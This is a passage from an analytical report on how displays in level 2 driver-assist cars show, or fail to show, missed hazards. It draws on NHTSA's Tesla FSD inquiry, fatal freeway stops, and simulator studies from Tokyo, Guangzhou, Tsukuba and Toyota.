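The agency also asked about two possible remedies. The first is a method Tesla calls "direct photon-counting", which the company said in April 2025 eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. NHTSA asked which cars have it and how well it works. Reading the camera sensor better could plausibly help with glare, but it can't recover light that thick dust has blocked. The second remedy is radar, which can often detect vehicles through fog and dust. Tesla had given the agency an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", and NHTSA requested everything related to it. The title suggests that the document favors radar, but the letter does not describe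 its contents. The Ford crashes show that a car with radar can still fail to respond to a stopped vehicle.

NHTSA asked Tesla to reconstruct what the screen would have shown before and during each crash, and to provide drawings of FSD's planned path. This request is the most useful one for this report because the material, compared with the camera video, could show whether FSD missed an object, detected it but left it off the screen, or displayed it and drove into it anyway. NHTSA also asked for any research on whether owners understand what FSD can and cannot do in poor visibility. Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply.

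### Teslas that stopped on the freeway

*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that two drivers died in October 2025 after their 2020 Tesla Model 3s stopped in live freeway lanes and other vehicles hit the cars. The first car stopped in the centre lane of a Florida highway at about 9:25 pm, and a truck knocked it into another truck. The second stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, just after 3 am, and a pickup struck it from behind.

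Florida troopers could not say why the first car had stopped (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway*). Tesla's reports to NHTSA list driver assistance as verified engaged in both crashes, which Lambert (2026) called nearly identical in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*. The reports do not establish that the automation caused either stop. According to TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes*, they suggest only that a level 2 system was engaged within 30 seconds of impact.

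If the automation did stop the cars, it may have braked for something that was not there, or it may have responded as designed to an inattentive driver. According to Tesla, if a driver ignores repeated warnings and does not resume steering, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on its hazard lights and slows to a complete stop. A driver who was asleep or ill could have triggered this safety feature in a place where stopping was very dangerous.

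A car braking by itself is a different problem from a missed hazard, because the software has issued the command and may hold a record of what triggered it. A display could therefore show the driver the supposed obstacle or explain that the car is stopping because nobody has responded. The explanation would help only a driver who was awake and knew what to do next.

The reports may give the reason for the stops, but the public can't read it. Tesla redacted the description of each crash, the software version and whether the car was inside its intended operating area, as confidential business information. The Dutch regulator, which approved FSD in April 2026, also kept its safety review secret at Tesla's request, according to Popa. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported on further deaths and also found the federal records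 redacted.

### Tesla's safety claims

Tesla argues that its systems make driving safer, often citing crash statistics. In posts that NHTSA quotes in its letter, the company says that using FSD "makes it even safer" and that FSD can react safely to even the rarest situations because Tesla's fleet covers so much distance. Some of the claims concern the conditions under investigation. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that it "can operate in all conditions". When a user asked whether he could text while using it, Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes", although the manual tells drivers not to use handheld devices. NHTSA asked Tesla whether each claim is accurate and whether it implies that FSD is more capable than it is.

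The main objection to Tesla's crash statistics is that they leave out most crashes. Tesla usually reports miles driven per crash in which an airbag or a similar explosive-triggered safety device went off. NHTSA found that airbags deployed in only 18% of the crashes reported to US police in 2021. Comparing a rate based on airbag crashes with the national rate for all police-reported crashes would make a car of average safety look more than five times safer than average. Tesla can also miss severe crashes, because a car can't send its data without a mobile signal or a working antenna.

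Comparing Teslas with and without Autopilot avoids part of this problem when both rates use the same measure. But Tesla intends Autopilot for multi-lane roads with clear markings, where drivers cover many miles without city junctions or pedestrians. The two rates therefore also reflect different kinds of driving.

Even a perfect crash rate would reflect the driver and the automation together. If FSD misses a stopped car and the driver brakes in time, the drive counts as miles without a crash. An owner therefore can't use the rate to learn how often FSD misses things, which they would need to know to decide how closely to watch it.

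## The Tokyo experiment: marking every object the system recognises

If a display marks every object the car has recognised, a driver can in principle use it to find the ones the car has missed. A driver who sees a van on the road but no mark for it on the display can conclude that the car has not detected it. Wang and colleagues designed their display with this inference in mind, whereas Tesla's screen leaves drivers to work it out for themselves.

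A box around a pedestrian can draw the driver's attention to someone they had overlooked. When the system doesn't recognise a pedestrian, no box appears, so the driver has to spot them unaided.

### Looking for something that isn't there

People find a missing feature more slowly than an added one. Treisman and Souther (1985), in *Search Asymmetry*, showed eight students cards with up to 12 circles and asked whether an odd one was present. When the odd one was a circle with a short line across its edge, each extra plain circle added about 4 milliseconds to the search time. When it was a plain circle among circles with lines, each extra circle added about 20 milliseconds. With 12 circles on the card, the students missed the plain one 13.9% of the time, while error rates in all the other conditions stayed below 4%.

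Treisman and Souther explain that when only the odd circle has a line, a viewer can take in the whole card at once, because a line anywhere shows that the circle is there. To find the only circle without a line, the viewer has to check the circles one by one. *Sequential search asymmetry* reports the same difference when pictures or sounds come one after another, which is closer to what a driver experiences.

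These delays are short. Even in the harder version, going from one circle to 12 added only about 0.2 seconds. But the students had nothing else to do, and half of the cards contained what they were looking for. A driver has to look from the road to the display and match moving objects to boxes. Practice might help, since Treisman and Souther cite earlier work in which people learned, after long training, to immediately spot targets they once had to search for. According to *Metacognitive asymmetries in visual perception*, search asymmetries also arise when something departs from what people expect. An owner who is used to seeing a box around every car might therefore easily notice a car without one.

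That would require the owner to keep checking, and people become worse at finding things that rarely appear. *Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022), which NTSB cited after the San Antonio crash, reports experiments on rare hazards using dashcam clips lasting a third of a second. Participants missed 18% of the hazards when half of the clips contained one, and 40% when only 4% did. False alarms fell at the same time, from 8.6% to 1.4%. Participants could still tell hazards from ordinary traffic about as well, but they wanted stronger evidence before reporting one. In a further experiment, warning half of the participants about this effect and asking them to guard against it made no measurable difference.

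The effect persists even for very dangerous hazards. In *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, Song and Wolfe (2024) reanalysed the same data using other drivers' ratings of how dangerous each clip looked. Among the most dangerous quarter of hazards, participants who got feedback on their answers missed at least twice as many when hazards were rare. The effect also appears when people drive in a simulator. Beanland, Lenné and Underwood (2014) found in *Safety in numbers* that drivers took longer to detect motorcycles if they had met few of them, and the same was true of buses.

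The effect of rarity mostly disappeared when participants no longer got feedback after each clip on whether they had been right. Kosovicheva and colleagues suggest that drivers on real roads give themselves this feedback when they notice that they did not need to brake. A driver who checks a display and finds a box around everything similarly learns that the check was unnecessary. This comparison is an extrapolation, because the participants were looking for hazards, not missing boxes.

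### "Nothing is marked, so the road is clear"

Drivers can also use the display in an easier way, by concluding that their lane is clear when nothing in it is marked. They can do this without looking at the road. The conclusion is nearly always right, which is dangerous because drivers can come to rely on it and miss an object the system hasn't detected.

Suppose a road consists of 10,000 short stretches, 1% of which contain a hazard. Suppose also that the car's display fails to mark 5% of hazards and never marks a clear stretch by mistake. The display then marks 95 of the 100 hazards and leaves five unmarked. The driver passes 9,905 unmarked stretches, of which 9,900 are clear, or 1,980 out of every 1,981.

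A driver who checks the road carefully on every unmarked stretch finds a missed hazard once in 1,981 checks. Better recognition software makes the checks even less rewarding:

| Share of hazards left unmarked | Unmarked hazards in 10,000 stretches | Checks for each one found | Total time, at half a second per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 1,981 | 17 minutes |
| 1% | 1 | 9,901 | 1 hour 23 minutes |
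| 0.1% | 0.1 | 99,001 | 13 hours 45 minutes |

With the last of these systems, a driver could check carefully for months without finding anything. Hazards that need an immediate response probably occur on far fewer than one stretch in 100, so in practice a driver would have to check for even longer.

A missing mark is evidence of an empty lane, because an unmarked stretch is 99.95% likely to be clear, compared with 99% for any stretch. Relying on missing marks does harm when it replaces looking at the road. Suppose an attentive driver overlooks two of the 100 hazards. If the same driver relies on the display alone, they miss five. If they use both, and the two kinds of miss are unrelated, they miss only 0.1 on average, or one hazard in 100,000 stretches. In practice, the combination would do less well, because darkness and fog hide things from both people and cameras.

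If the software left only 1% of hazards unmarked, a driver who relied entirely on the display would miss fewer hazards than one who only watched the road, but would lose most of the benefit of combining the two.

Radiologists face a similar problem when software marks areas of a mammogram that may contain a cancer. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, notes that correct marks help people and incorrect ones make them worse at searching. In her experiments, participants missed fewer cancers when they searched the image before seeing the marks, and raised no more false alarms. Looking at the road before the display is good advice for drivers too, but the road, unlike a mammogram, can change before they look at it again.

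### What the Tokyo drivers learned

Yang, Inoue and colleagues (2021), in *Influences on Drivers' Understandings of Systems by Presenting Image Recognition Results*, tested a display of this kind at the University of Tokyo. They hoped it would teach drivers the system's limits as they drove, since few people learn them from the manual. In research they cite, about 40% of vehicle users had not read it and the rest had read only half.

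The 18 participants, aged 20 to 25, sat in a simulator while a level 2 system followed another car along a Japanese main road at 60 km/h. One group had a head-up display on the dashboard that showed a box around each object the system recognised, while the other group had no display. The boxes came from real recognition software, which analysed the simulator's images 15 times a second. The researchers had set the software to recognise cars, buses and trucks but not motorcycles or pylons, the cones that close off a lane.

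Each participant made two drives. Along the way, pylons closed the lane beside them, motorcycles appeared in the next lane, and cars pulled out of side roads without entering the driver's lane. None of this required a response, but drivers with the display could notice that it never drew a box around the pylons or motorcycles. An emergency occurred towards the end of each drive. In one, a car pulled out in front of the driver too late for the adaptive cruise control to handle. In the other, the car ahead changed lanes and revealed pylons, much as in Volvo's experiments. The researchers had told participants to be ready to take over, but not what would happen.

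Participants rated 18 statements about the system before the first drive and after each of the two drives. The table gives p-values for some of these statements. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference between the groups at least as large as the one observed if the display had no effect.

| Statement | Before driving | After one drive | After both drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system can recognise motorcycles | 0.82 | 0.003 | 0.0004 |
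| It can recognise bicycles | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| It can recognise pedestrians | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| It can recognise objects other than vehicles | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.045 |
| It can work safely with motorcycles | 0.52 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| It can work safely with pylons | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| It is reliable | 0.19 | 1.0 | 0.41 |

Drivers who had seen the boxes understood better than the other group that the system could not recognise motorcycles. The two groups also differed about bicycles. The researchers had not planned any bicycle hazards, so the drivers who saw the boxes may have generalised from motorcycles. That was a sensible guess about this software, but another system might recognise only one of the two.

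The groups did not differ measurably on pylons. Yang and colleagues think the drivers without a display had learned about pylons from the emergency. If so, they learned about as much from that one event as the others did from two drives with the boxes, which would agree with the Virginia finding that surprises change drivers' behaviour more than briefings do.

The researchers made 54 comparisons (18 statements at three points in time) and did not correct for the number. If the display had no effect, about three comparisons would still be expected to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05. Nine did, all after driving. That is more than chance would normally produce, but the same people answered all the questions, so the nine results are not independent evidence. A strict correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, lowering it to 0.0009, and only the result for recognising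 motorcycles after both drives meets it. The evidence that drivers learned about motorcycles is therefore fairly good for such a small study, but the evidence for the other effects is weak.

The questionnaire may also have helped them learn. Before the drive, it asked whether the system could recognise motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians, so drivers with the display could then look for the answers. Car owners would not be given these questions.

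### Why the display did not speed up takeovers

Yang and colleagues found that understanding the system better did not make drivers respond significantly sooner to either the car that pulled out (p = 0.56) or the pylons (p = 0.64). The pylons are more relevant here because the software never recognised them. It did detect the car, but late, showing no box until the car began to pull out.

With about nine drivers in each group, the study could reliably detect only a very large difference between the groups, at least about 1.4 times the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual drivers' times vary). If the standard deviation was half a second, the display could have shortened or lengthened drivers' times by half a second without the study detecting it. At 60 km/h, a car travels eight metres in that time.

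Some participants said afterwards that they had been looking at the display when the hazard appeared. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may have delayed these drivers' responses, even if they then recognised the danger quickly. The researchers do not report how many drivers this affected or how long the glances lasted, so the explanation is plausible but not backed by measurements.

To catch the system's misses, a driver has to keep checking the display, so some time looking away from the road is hard to avoid. Someone who checks the display for half a second every five seconds spends 10% of the drive looking at it, so about one sudden hazard in ten will begin during a check. The Tokyo simulator kept the car 20 metres behind the one in front, a gap of 1.2 seconds. If the car in front braked hard at the start of a one-second glance, most of that time would have passed before the driver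 looked up.

Marking every object may also give drivers too much to look at. *Effects of Augmented-Reality-Based Assisting Interfaces on Drivers' Object-wise Situational Awareness* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) warns that too much information can distract or overwhelm drivers. In its simulator experiment with 20 people, the effect of highlighting an object on drivers' awareness of it depended on the traffic density and on the object's type and location. This is an argument for highlighting only some objects. But if a display leaves out objects that its designers consider unimportant, drivers can no longer tell from a missing mark that the system has failed to detect something, which is already a problem with Tesla's screen.

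### Lasting blind spots and one-off misses

The software missed the motorcycles every time, and drivers can learn about a consistent blind spot like this from very few examples. Suppose a driver thinks it equally likely that the system never recognises motorcycles and that it misses only one in 20. After seeing one motorcycle without a box, the driver should consider the first possibility 20 times as likely as the second, and after two, 400 times as likely. From then on, the driver can brake for a motorcycle without looking at the display.

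A one-off miss is much harder to catch. In the Philadelphia crash, the Ford in effect did not detect the Elantra until the last 0.4 seconds. An owner who had spent months watching boxes appear around cars would have learned that the system recognises cars, which is true in general but would have been wrong to rely on that night. A more exact rule wouldn't have helped either, because a driver who knows that a system misses one car in 1,000 still can't tell which one it will miss.

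To catch a one-off miss, the driver has to use the display during the emergency. In the earlier example of the stopped van, the driver had at most 2.9 seconds to step in. If checking the display takes one second and getting the brakes fully on takes another, 0.9 seconds remain for everything else. A driver who has already seen the van and is unsure whether the car will respond would usually do better to brake than to check the display. A box around the van wouldn't show that the car will brake, because a car can detect an obstacle without slowing for it, as with the Mach-E's 65 mph rule.

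Yang and colleagues built the same gaps into the software for both drives, so they did not test whether drivers can catch one-off misses. Their result supports using a display to teach drivers what a system consistently fails to recognise. That knowledge can go out of date when carmakers update the software. A driver who still believes the car can't recognise motorcycles after an update has fixed the problem will merely brake too often, but it is dangerous to keep trusting the system after an update has made recognition worse.

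### Later experiments in the Japanese programme

The Tokyo experiment was part of SIP-adus, a Japanese government research programme on automated driving. SIP-adus' *HMI and User Education FY 2020 Report* (2021) describes a follow-up by the same group, again with 18 drivers, that compared the original display with one that projected the information onto the windscreen. Drivers tried two versions of the software, only one of which could recognise motorcycles and pylons, with each display and with none. At the end, a motorcycle slowed down and moved into the driver's lane.

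Drivers intervened faster with the windscreen projection but not with the original display, although the original gave them a better understanding of what the system could do. This fits the idea that looking down at a separate display delays drivers. However, SIP-adus gives no response times and does not separate the results for the two versions of the software. The projection may have worked by drawing attention to motorcycles that the car had recognised, in which case the improvement would not be evidence of how drivers respond to objects the car misses.

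The group's later work added a display that used a map to mark dangerous places, so it didn't depend on the sensors detecting anything. In a simulator, drivers approached a junction where an oncoming car suddenly turned across their path, and the level 2 system gave no warning. SIP-adus reports that drivers left the largest margin when they had both the map display and one showing the objects the system had recognised. A map can't show whether a car is about to turn, but it can prompt the driver to look at the junction before one does.

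Another experiment in the programme, run in a small simulator at the University of Tsukuba, had tested displays using obstacles that the system missed, such as a pylon or a cardboard box. SIP-adus' *Human Factor / Experimental Demonstration / HMI FY2017 Report* says that 60 drivers aged 60 or over saw displays of the recognised objects, the car's intended action, both or neither. The researchers had expected showing the recognised objects to help, but found no noticeable effect. Showing both looked slightly better. They could not tell whether the small groups, the simple simulator or the drivers' age had hidden a benefit.

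A follow-up with 40 younger drivers, in SIP-adus' *Human Factor / Experimental Demonstration / HMI FY2018 Report*, compared this display with a simplified version. Drivers responded appropriately to a hazard the system missed, even with the simplified version. Since nobody drove without a display, the result can't show whether either display helped.

Telling drivers in advance what the system would miss produced a clearer result. In a separate 2017 experiment, also at Tsukuba, 15 older drivers heard about specific scenes in which the system would overlook a hazard, and 15 others did not. When the system missed a pylon or a cardboard box, the first group crashed in one of 30 encounters and the second in eight of 30. With a stopped vehicle, one driver from the first group crashed and none from the second. SIP-adus reports a total of one crash for the first group, but its table lists two, so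 the overall difference looks somewhat larger than it was.

Volvo's drivers had also heard about objects in the lane, and many of them still crashed. The Tsukuba drivers met several missed obstacles in one session, so they had less time to build trust and more reason to expect the next one. The descriptions may also have helped because they were concrete. A driver who already knows that the car misses cardboard boxes does not need to check a display for them. SIP-adus concludes that developers should work out from the sensors' capabilities which obstacles a system is likely to miss, and tell users beforehand. Developers can warn users only about the blind spots they know of, whereas a display that marks every recognised object might also let drivers discover others.

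## The Guangzhou experiment: showing detections and the planned path

A car that has missed a pedestrian can't mark them for the driver, but it can still show its planned path. If that path runs through someone standing in the road, a driver who looks at the road can see that something is wrong without having to notice that the person isn't marked. Wang and colleagues compared marked detections and a planned path, separately and together, in a driving simulator at the Guangzhou campus of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

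### Four displays and six failures

The 48 participants were aged 23 to 42 and already knew level 2 systems. Each drove with one of four displays, either by day or at night, which made eight groups of six. The graphics lay over the view of the road, as on an augmented-reality head-up display.

| Display | In normal driving | When the car missed a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| None | The road only | The road only |
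| Marked detections | Coloured, labelled boxes around pedestrians, vehicles, obstacles, signs and traffic lights | No box around the hazard |
| Planned path | A green line showing the next three to five seconds of travel, with a shaded stopping zone | The line ran through the hazard |
| Both | Boxes and line | The line ran through an unmarked hazard |

Every driver met six silent failures on one loop through a simulated town. In three, the hazard was visible from the start, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light or a parked car pulling out. In the other three, something hid it at first. For example, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked car, or trees and fences blocked the view at a junction. Drivers could see the hazard, or the object hiding it, 8 to 15 seconds before the collision, whereas Volvo's drivers had a clear view for 2.5 seconds.

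The researchers drove the route themselves, recorded it, and played the recording back with graphics they had added without using recognition software. Where the script called for a failure, they left out a box or ran the path through a hazard. Every participant therefore faced the same failures, but the graphics were probably steadier than those in a real car, where boxes can flicker and the path can shift from moment to moment.

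A takeover counted as successful if the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees, or pressed the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way down, before the collision. The simulator then skipped the rest of the event, so drivers didn't have to actually avoid the collision. On average, they acted 1.1 seconds before it would have happened. The distances and times in the paper imply that the car approached at no more than about 30 km/h. Hard braking from that speed stops a car within the distance it would otherwise cover in about half a second, so the average driver would have stopped in time. But the times varied widely (the standard deviation was almost a second), so some of the successful takeovers would probably have ended in a crash.

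The drivers also expected failures. Before the experiment they practised taking over, learned to read their display and went through one silent failure. Then they met a failure about every five minutes, whereas a driver on a real road might go months without one. *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard, 2025) cites an analysis of many earlier studies in which drivers took twice as long to detect completely unexpected events as expected ones.

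### What the displays changed

After each event, drivers rated their situation awareness, their trust in the system and how safe they had felt. The table compares each display with no display.

| Display | Self-rated awareness (seven-point scale) | Trust (ratings ran from 0 to 91) | Takeover success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked detections | +0.61 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
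| Planned path | No significant difference | +15.5 | No significant difference |
| Both | No significant difference | +20.8 | No significant difference |

Drivers' awareness was also 0.45 points higher with marked detections alone than with both graphics. This is odd, because drivers with both graphics saw the same boxes and should also have had the clearest sign of a failure, a planned path running through someone without a box. Wang and colleagues combined the two graphics with this in mind.

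They attribute this to overload, citing the experiment by Gao and colleagues. In that study, highlighting mostly helped. In light traffic, 55% of drivers who had started with poor awareness of an object improved when the display highlighted it, compared with 37% without highlighting. In dense traffic, highlighting made drivers less likely to stay aware of one car directly in front of them, but that was only one of several objects, so the result is weak evidence for a general claim about clutter. The Guangzhou paper also does not measure workload separately, and the confidence interval for the 0.45-point difference runs from 0.04 to 0.87. With 12 drivers per display, a few people who happened to rate themselves low could account for the difference.

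Lighting and the type of hazard affected takeovers far more than the displays did. In the fitted model, a driver with a 95% chance of taking over by day would have about a 56% chance at night, other things being equal. Drivers acted about 0.6 seconds later at night and about 1.1 seconds earlier when the hazard was visible from the start.

Overall, drivers took over in 186 of 218 events (85%). Forty-eight drivers with six failures each should have produced 288 events, and the paper does not explain the missing 70. It also does not compare how often drivers with each display took over when nothing was wrong. This comparison matters because drivers can catch more failures just by taking over more often, and owners may switch the system off if its display prompts needless takeovers.

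The lack of a significant effect on takeovers is also only weak evidence that the displays don't work. The researchers calculated that the experiment had a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

### The path model

Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the displays helped drivers take over by raising their awareness. They base this on a path model (unrelated to the path on the display), which splits a display's effect into an indirect part, due to changes in awareness, and a direct part. If a display raises awareness by *a*, and each extra unit of awareness raises takeover success by *b*, the indirect effect is *a* × *b*. The direct effect is any difference in takeover success between drivers with the same awareness but different displays.

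For marked detections, *a* is 0.84 and *b* is 0.51, so the indirect effect is 0.43. The last column below adds the two parts together, which the paper does not do.

| Display, compared with none | Effect on awareness | Indirect effect on takeover success | Direct effect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked detections | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Planned path | 0.64 | 0.33 | −0.34 | About 0 |
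| Both | 0.41 | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

All three indirect effects are statistically significant, and none of the direct effects is. Wang and colleagues call this pattern consistent with "full mediation", meaning that the displays work only by raising awareness. For the planned path, however, the estimated direct effect is negative and cancels the indirect benefit. The total effect is what matters to a driver choosing a display, and the best estimate is that showing the path made no difference.

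These estimates are also very uncertain. The confidence interval for the direct effect of marked detections runs from −0.68 to 0.70. On the scale that such models normally use, this effect could move a driver who would take over 80% of the time without a display to anywhere between about 56% and 94%. The non-significant direct effect is therefore compatible with a large benefit or serious harm.

More seriously, the researchers could decide which display each driver used but not how aware each driver was, so awareness and success could have risen together for other reasons. Some people are better drivers, and an easily seen event will produce both high awareness ratings and prompt takeovers. A separate regression still linked awareness to success after controlling for lighting and hazard type, which answers part of this objection but does not account for differences between people.

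Drivers gave their ratings when they already knew the outcome, as with Volvo's trust ratings. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which is harder to resolve. Success may have raised the ratings rather than the other way round, and the model would produce much the same numbers either way.

The brain recordings offer a little support for the ratings. Drivers who rated their awareness higher had weaker alpha waves towards the back of the head during the event, which researchers often take as a sign of visual attention. But the statistical model of this relationship explained only about 5% of the variation in the signal. The researchers also tested models in which the displays affected brain and muscle activity by changing drivers' awareness, but none fitted the data.

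The path model and the simpler regression also gave different results for self-rated awareness. Marked detections raised it in both analyses, but the other two displays, including the planned path, raised it only in the path model for takeover success. The regression comparisons included a correction for testing several pairs of displays, which may explain the difference.

### Trust in a system that keeps failing

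The clearest effect of showing the planned path was to raise trust. Drivers gave all these ratings just after the automation had failed, and those who had seen the path still trusted the automation more than those who had seen no display. Wang and colleagues treat this as a success and recommend showing the car's intentions to build confidence. More confidence isn't obviously good when a level 2 system misses pedestrians, since all 21 of the Volvo drivers who crashed reported high trust.

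A more favourable reading is that drivers might reasonably trust a system more if they can see its mistakes before they cause harm. Drivers' questionnaire answers may also reflect the several minutes of competent driving before each failure. A less welcome possibility is that a smooth green line looks reassuring wherever it leads. The Guangzhou data can't separate these explanations. They also don't show that trust did harm, since it wasn't among the predictors of takeover success in the final model.

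A supervising driver needs to trust the car less when it is about to do something wrong. An online experiment with 394 drivers in Australia looked at this more directly. Participants saw photographs of traffic with the car's intended path drawn on the road, and decided whether a human should intervene. They rated their trust at 5.5 out of 7 when the path was safe and 2.2 when it led to a crash. They chose correctly 87% of the time, although they made more mistakes with the unsafe paths.

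The participants could look at each picture for as long as they liked, and the instructions explained what an unsafe path looked like. Nobody saw the photographs without a path, so the 87% doesn't show how much the path helped. But the trust ratings show that people can use a path to tell one situation from another. The Guangzhou experiment could have tested the same thing in a moving car by also asking for ratings after stretches where the automation worked correctly.

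### Awareness at night

The paper is inconsistent about whether drivers were more aware at night. In its tables, self-rated awareness is 0.25 points lower at night than by day, and the results section also reports lower awareness at night. But the discussion and conclusion report higher awareness at night and describe a "night-time vigilance effect" in which lower trust keeps people alert.

The tables are more believable, because drivers at night also took over less often and later. The remaining evidence for extra vigilance is that trust was lower and drivers more often tensed an arm or leg muscle during the event, which could just as well mean they were nervous. Wang and colleagues use the effect to argue for displays that adapt to conditions. Such displays may be a good idea, but a designer who believed the discussion might decide that drivers need less help after dark, even though the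 takeover figures suggest they need more.

### Earlier tests of a projected path

Other experiments have found clearer benefits from showing drivers where the car is going. In one, 44 employees supervised automated driving on an urban expressway in Toyota's moving simulator. Half had a head-up display that continuously marked where the car would be one, two and three seconds later. The rest had a display that drew an arrow only when the car was about to change its path. Both displays also showed a yellow triangle when the car detected an object ahead. After about 20 minutes, the car failed to detect an object in its lane.

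| | Continuous path | Arrow for changes only |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided the object | 19 of 21 (90%) | 13 of 23 (57%) |
| Hands on the wheel, before impact | 4.0 s | 2.2 s |
| Started steering, before impact | 3.1 s | 2.0 s |

Drivers in both groups could have worked out from the missing triangle that the car had not detected the object. The 23 drivers with only the arrow would also have had to notice that no arrow had appeared, and ten of them crashed. The other group could see that the car was going to continue straight ahead. This is fairly direct evidence that drivers make better use of a visible path than of a missing mark. This experiment was also more realistic than the Guangzhou one in one important way, because each driver experienced a single failure after the automation had worked for a long time.

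All the participants worked for Toyota. They had also watched the car avoid an object only minutes earlier, so they knew what a proper avoidance looked like on the display. The researchers doubted whether the benefit would last once people were fully used to the system. Nobody drove without a display, so part of the gap could come from the arrow making drivers complacent.

Two further experiments had similar results. Jung, Labriola and Baek (2023), in *Projecting the planned trajectory of a Level-2 automated vehicle in the windshield*, studied silent failures with the planned path drawn over the road. According to Wang and colleagues, showing the path improved drivers' takeovers. Feierle, Schlichtherle and Bengler (2022), in *Augmented Reality Head-Up Display*, had 52 people take a partly automated drive through a simulated city. The automation malfunctioned twice without warning, once in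 its speed control and once in its steering. Drivers with the augmented-reality display took over sooner, crashed less often and looked less at the instrument panel than those with an ordinary display. They also trusted the system more, so higher trust and better takeovers can occur together. But many drivers crashed whichever display they used, and Feierle and colleagues conclude that partly automated city driving needs a fallback other than the driver.

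The Guangzhou experiment may have missed a similar benefit because the effect was harder to detect there. It had 12 drivers per display, compared with Toyota's 21 and 23, and it counted a touch of the brake just before impact as a success. The success rate was also 85%, which left little room for a display to improve it.

### How far ahead a path has to reach

A displayed path helps only once it reaches the hazard. At 100 km/h, a line showing the next three seconds is 83 metres long, so it reaches a stopped van three seconds before impact. Applying the brakes and stopping takes the distance the car would cover in about 2.7 seconds at that speed, which leaves the driver 0.3 seconds to notice the conflict and decide. A five-second line leaves 2.3 seconds. In town, at 50 km/h, the three-second line leaves 1.1 seconds, so a line length that works in a city simulator may be useless on a motorway.

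Even with a longer line, a driver would struggle to tell from 139 metres away whether the car intends to brake for the van. The car's five-second path reaches the van if the car doesn't intend to brake, and ends about 32 metres short if it intends to brake gently. To a driver whose eyes are 1.2 metres above the road, the end of the shorter path appears only 0.15 degrees below the van's wheels, less than a fifth of the van's apparent width.

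A planned swerve is much easier to see, and the successful avoidance in Toyota's simulator was a swerve. For braking, a change of colour would probably be clearer than a change of length. The display in the Australian photographs turned the path red when the car was going to slow down, yellow when it was going to cruise and green when it would hold its speed or accelerate. A driver approaching a van could look for red. That would also work for an obstacle that the car has detected but will not brake for, as with the Ford at over 65 mph. But the driver would have to notice that the path has *not* turned red, which brings back some of the difficulty of noticing missing marks.

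### Marked objects can hide unmarked ones

Graphics that draw attention to some things can draw it away from others. Yeh and Wickens (2001), in *Display signaling in augmented reality*, studied this with 16 military personnel who piloted an uncrewed aircraft while searching for camouflaged targets. The display cued some of the targets, and the cues were either fully or 75% reliable. In a dissertation on the same problem, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, Yeh (2000) reports that cues helped people find expected targets but drew attention away from unexpected ones, and that the size of this effect depended on the cues' reliability. In a related experiment, the unexpected target was a nuclear device. A cue to an ordinary target still drew participants' attention away from the device, even though they knew that reporting it was their top priority.

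Pilots have had similar trouble with head-up displays. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard describe an early NASA study in which two of eight pilots never noticed an aircraft taxiing onto their runway. The pilots also responded more slowly with a head-up display than with instruments lower down. Responses were again slower with the head-up display in a later, larger simulator experiment that used identical graphics in both positions. Psychologists call it inattentional blindness when a person looks at something but fails to perceive it because their attention is elsewhere.

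Graphics that outlined a real object, such as the runway, seemed to reduce the problem, but a "tunnel" showing the pilot where to fly seemed to increase it. This may be because the tunnel is compelling to follow and corresponds to nothing in the outside world. By that reasoning, a box around a pedestrian should be fairly safe, and a planned path should be more worrying because it resembles the tunnel. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard warn against applying aviation results directly to roads, where much more is going on. The tasks also differ, since a pilot has to fly along the tunnel and a level 2 driver only has to check the path.

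Tests with driving scenes have found the same trade-off. In Wang, Wu and Chen (2022), *Inattentional Blindness in Augmented Reality Head-Up Display-Assisted Driving*, 60 people watched one of three kinds of driving video and responded to critical events. They missed fewer crossing pedestrians when the display marked the pedestrians, and more when it marked only other things. In a second experiment, 20 people missed more unmarked pedestrians when the video was more demanding. The paper concludes that workload makes the display's harmful effect worse, but every video in that experiment had graphics, so the added workload might have caused just as many extra misses without them.

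A hazard's position in the view also matters. Chen, Song and Wang (2023), in *Inattentional blindness to unexpected hazard in augmented reality head-up display assisted driving*, showed 30 people a video in which pedestrians and motorcycles appeared unmarked. Towards the edge of the view, people missed more of these hazards when a graphic briefly overlapped them, but in the centre they missed more when the hazards were outside the graphic. A planned path takes up the centre of the view, so if the finding for the centre applies to it, drivers would be more likely to overlook someone beside the path, who may be about to step into it, than someone already on it.

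In the Guangzhou experiment, marking detections raised drivers' ratings of their own awareness, even though the relevant hazards were always unmarked. This seems to conflict with the video studies, but those measured whether people responded to a pedestrian rather than how they rated themselves. When Wang and colleagues measured takeovers, the benefit of the boxes was not statistically significant.

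The Guangzhou drivers had also practised with a failure and were waiting for the next one, so they were looking for an object without a box. An owner whose car has correctly drawn a box around every pedestrian for a year is closer to Yeh's participants, who didn't expect the unmarked target.

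## Displays that show how reliable the system is

A display can show how far the driver should rely on the system at that moment, without showing individual objects. A stack of bars, for instance, might be full on a clear motorway and drop as fog thickens or the lane markings fade. A drop gives the driver a reason to look up and get ready, though it doesn't show where to look. In principle, that could help with a hazard the car never detects.

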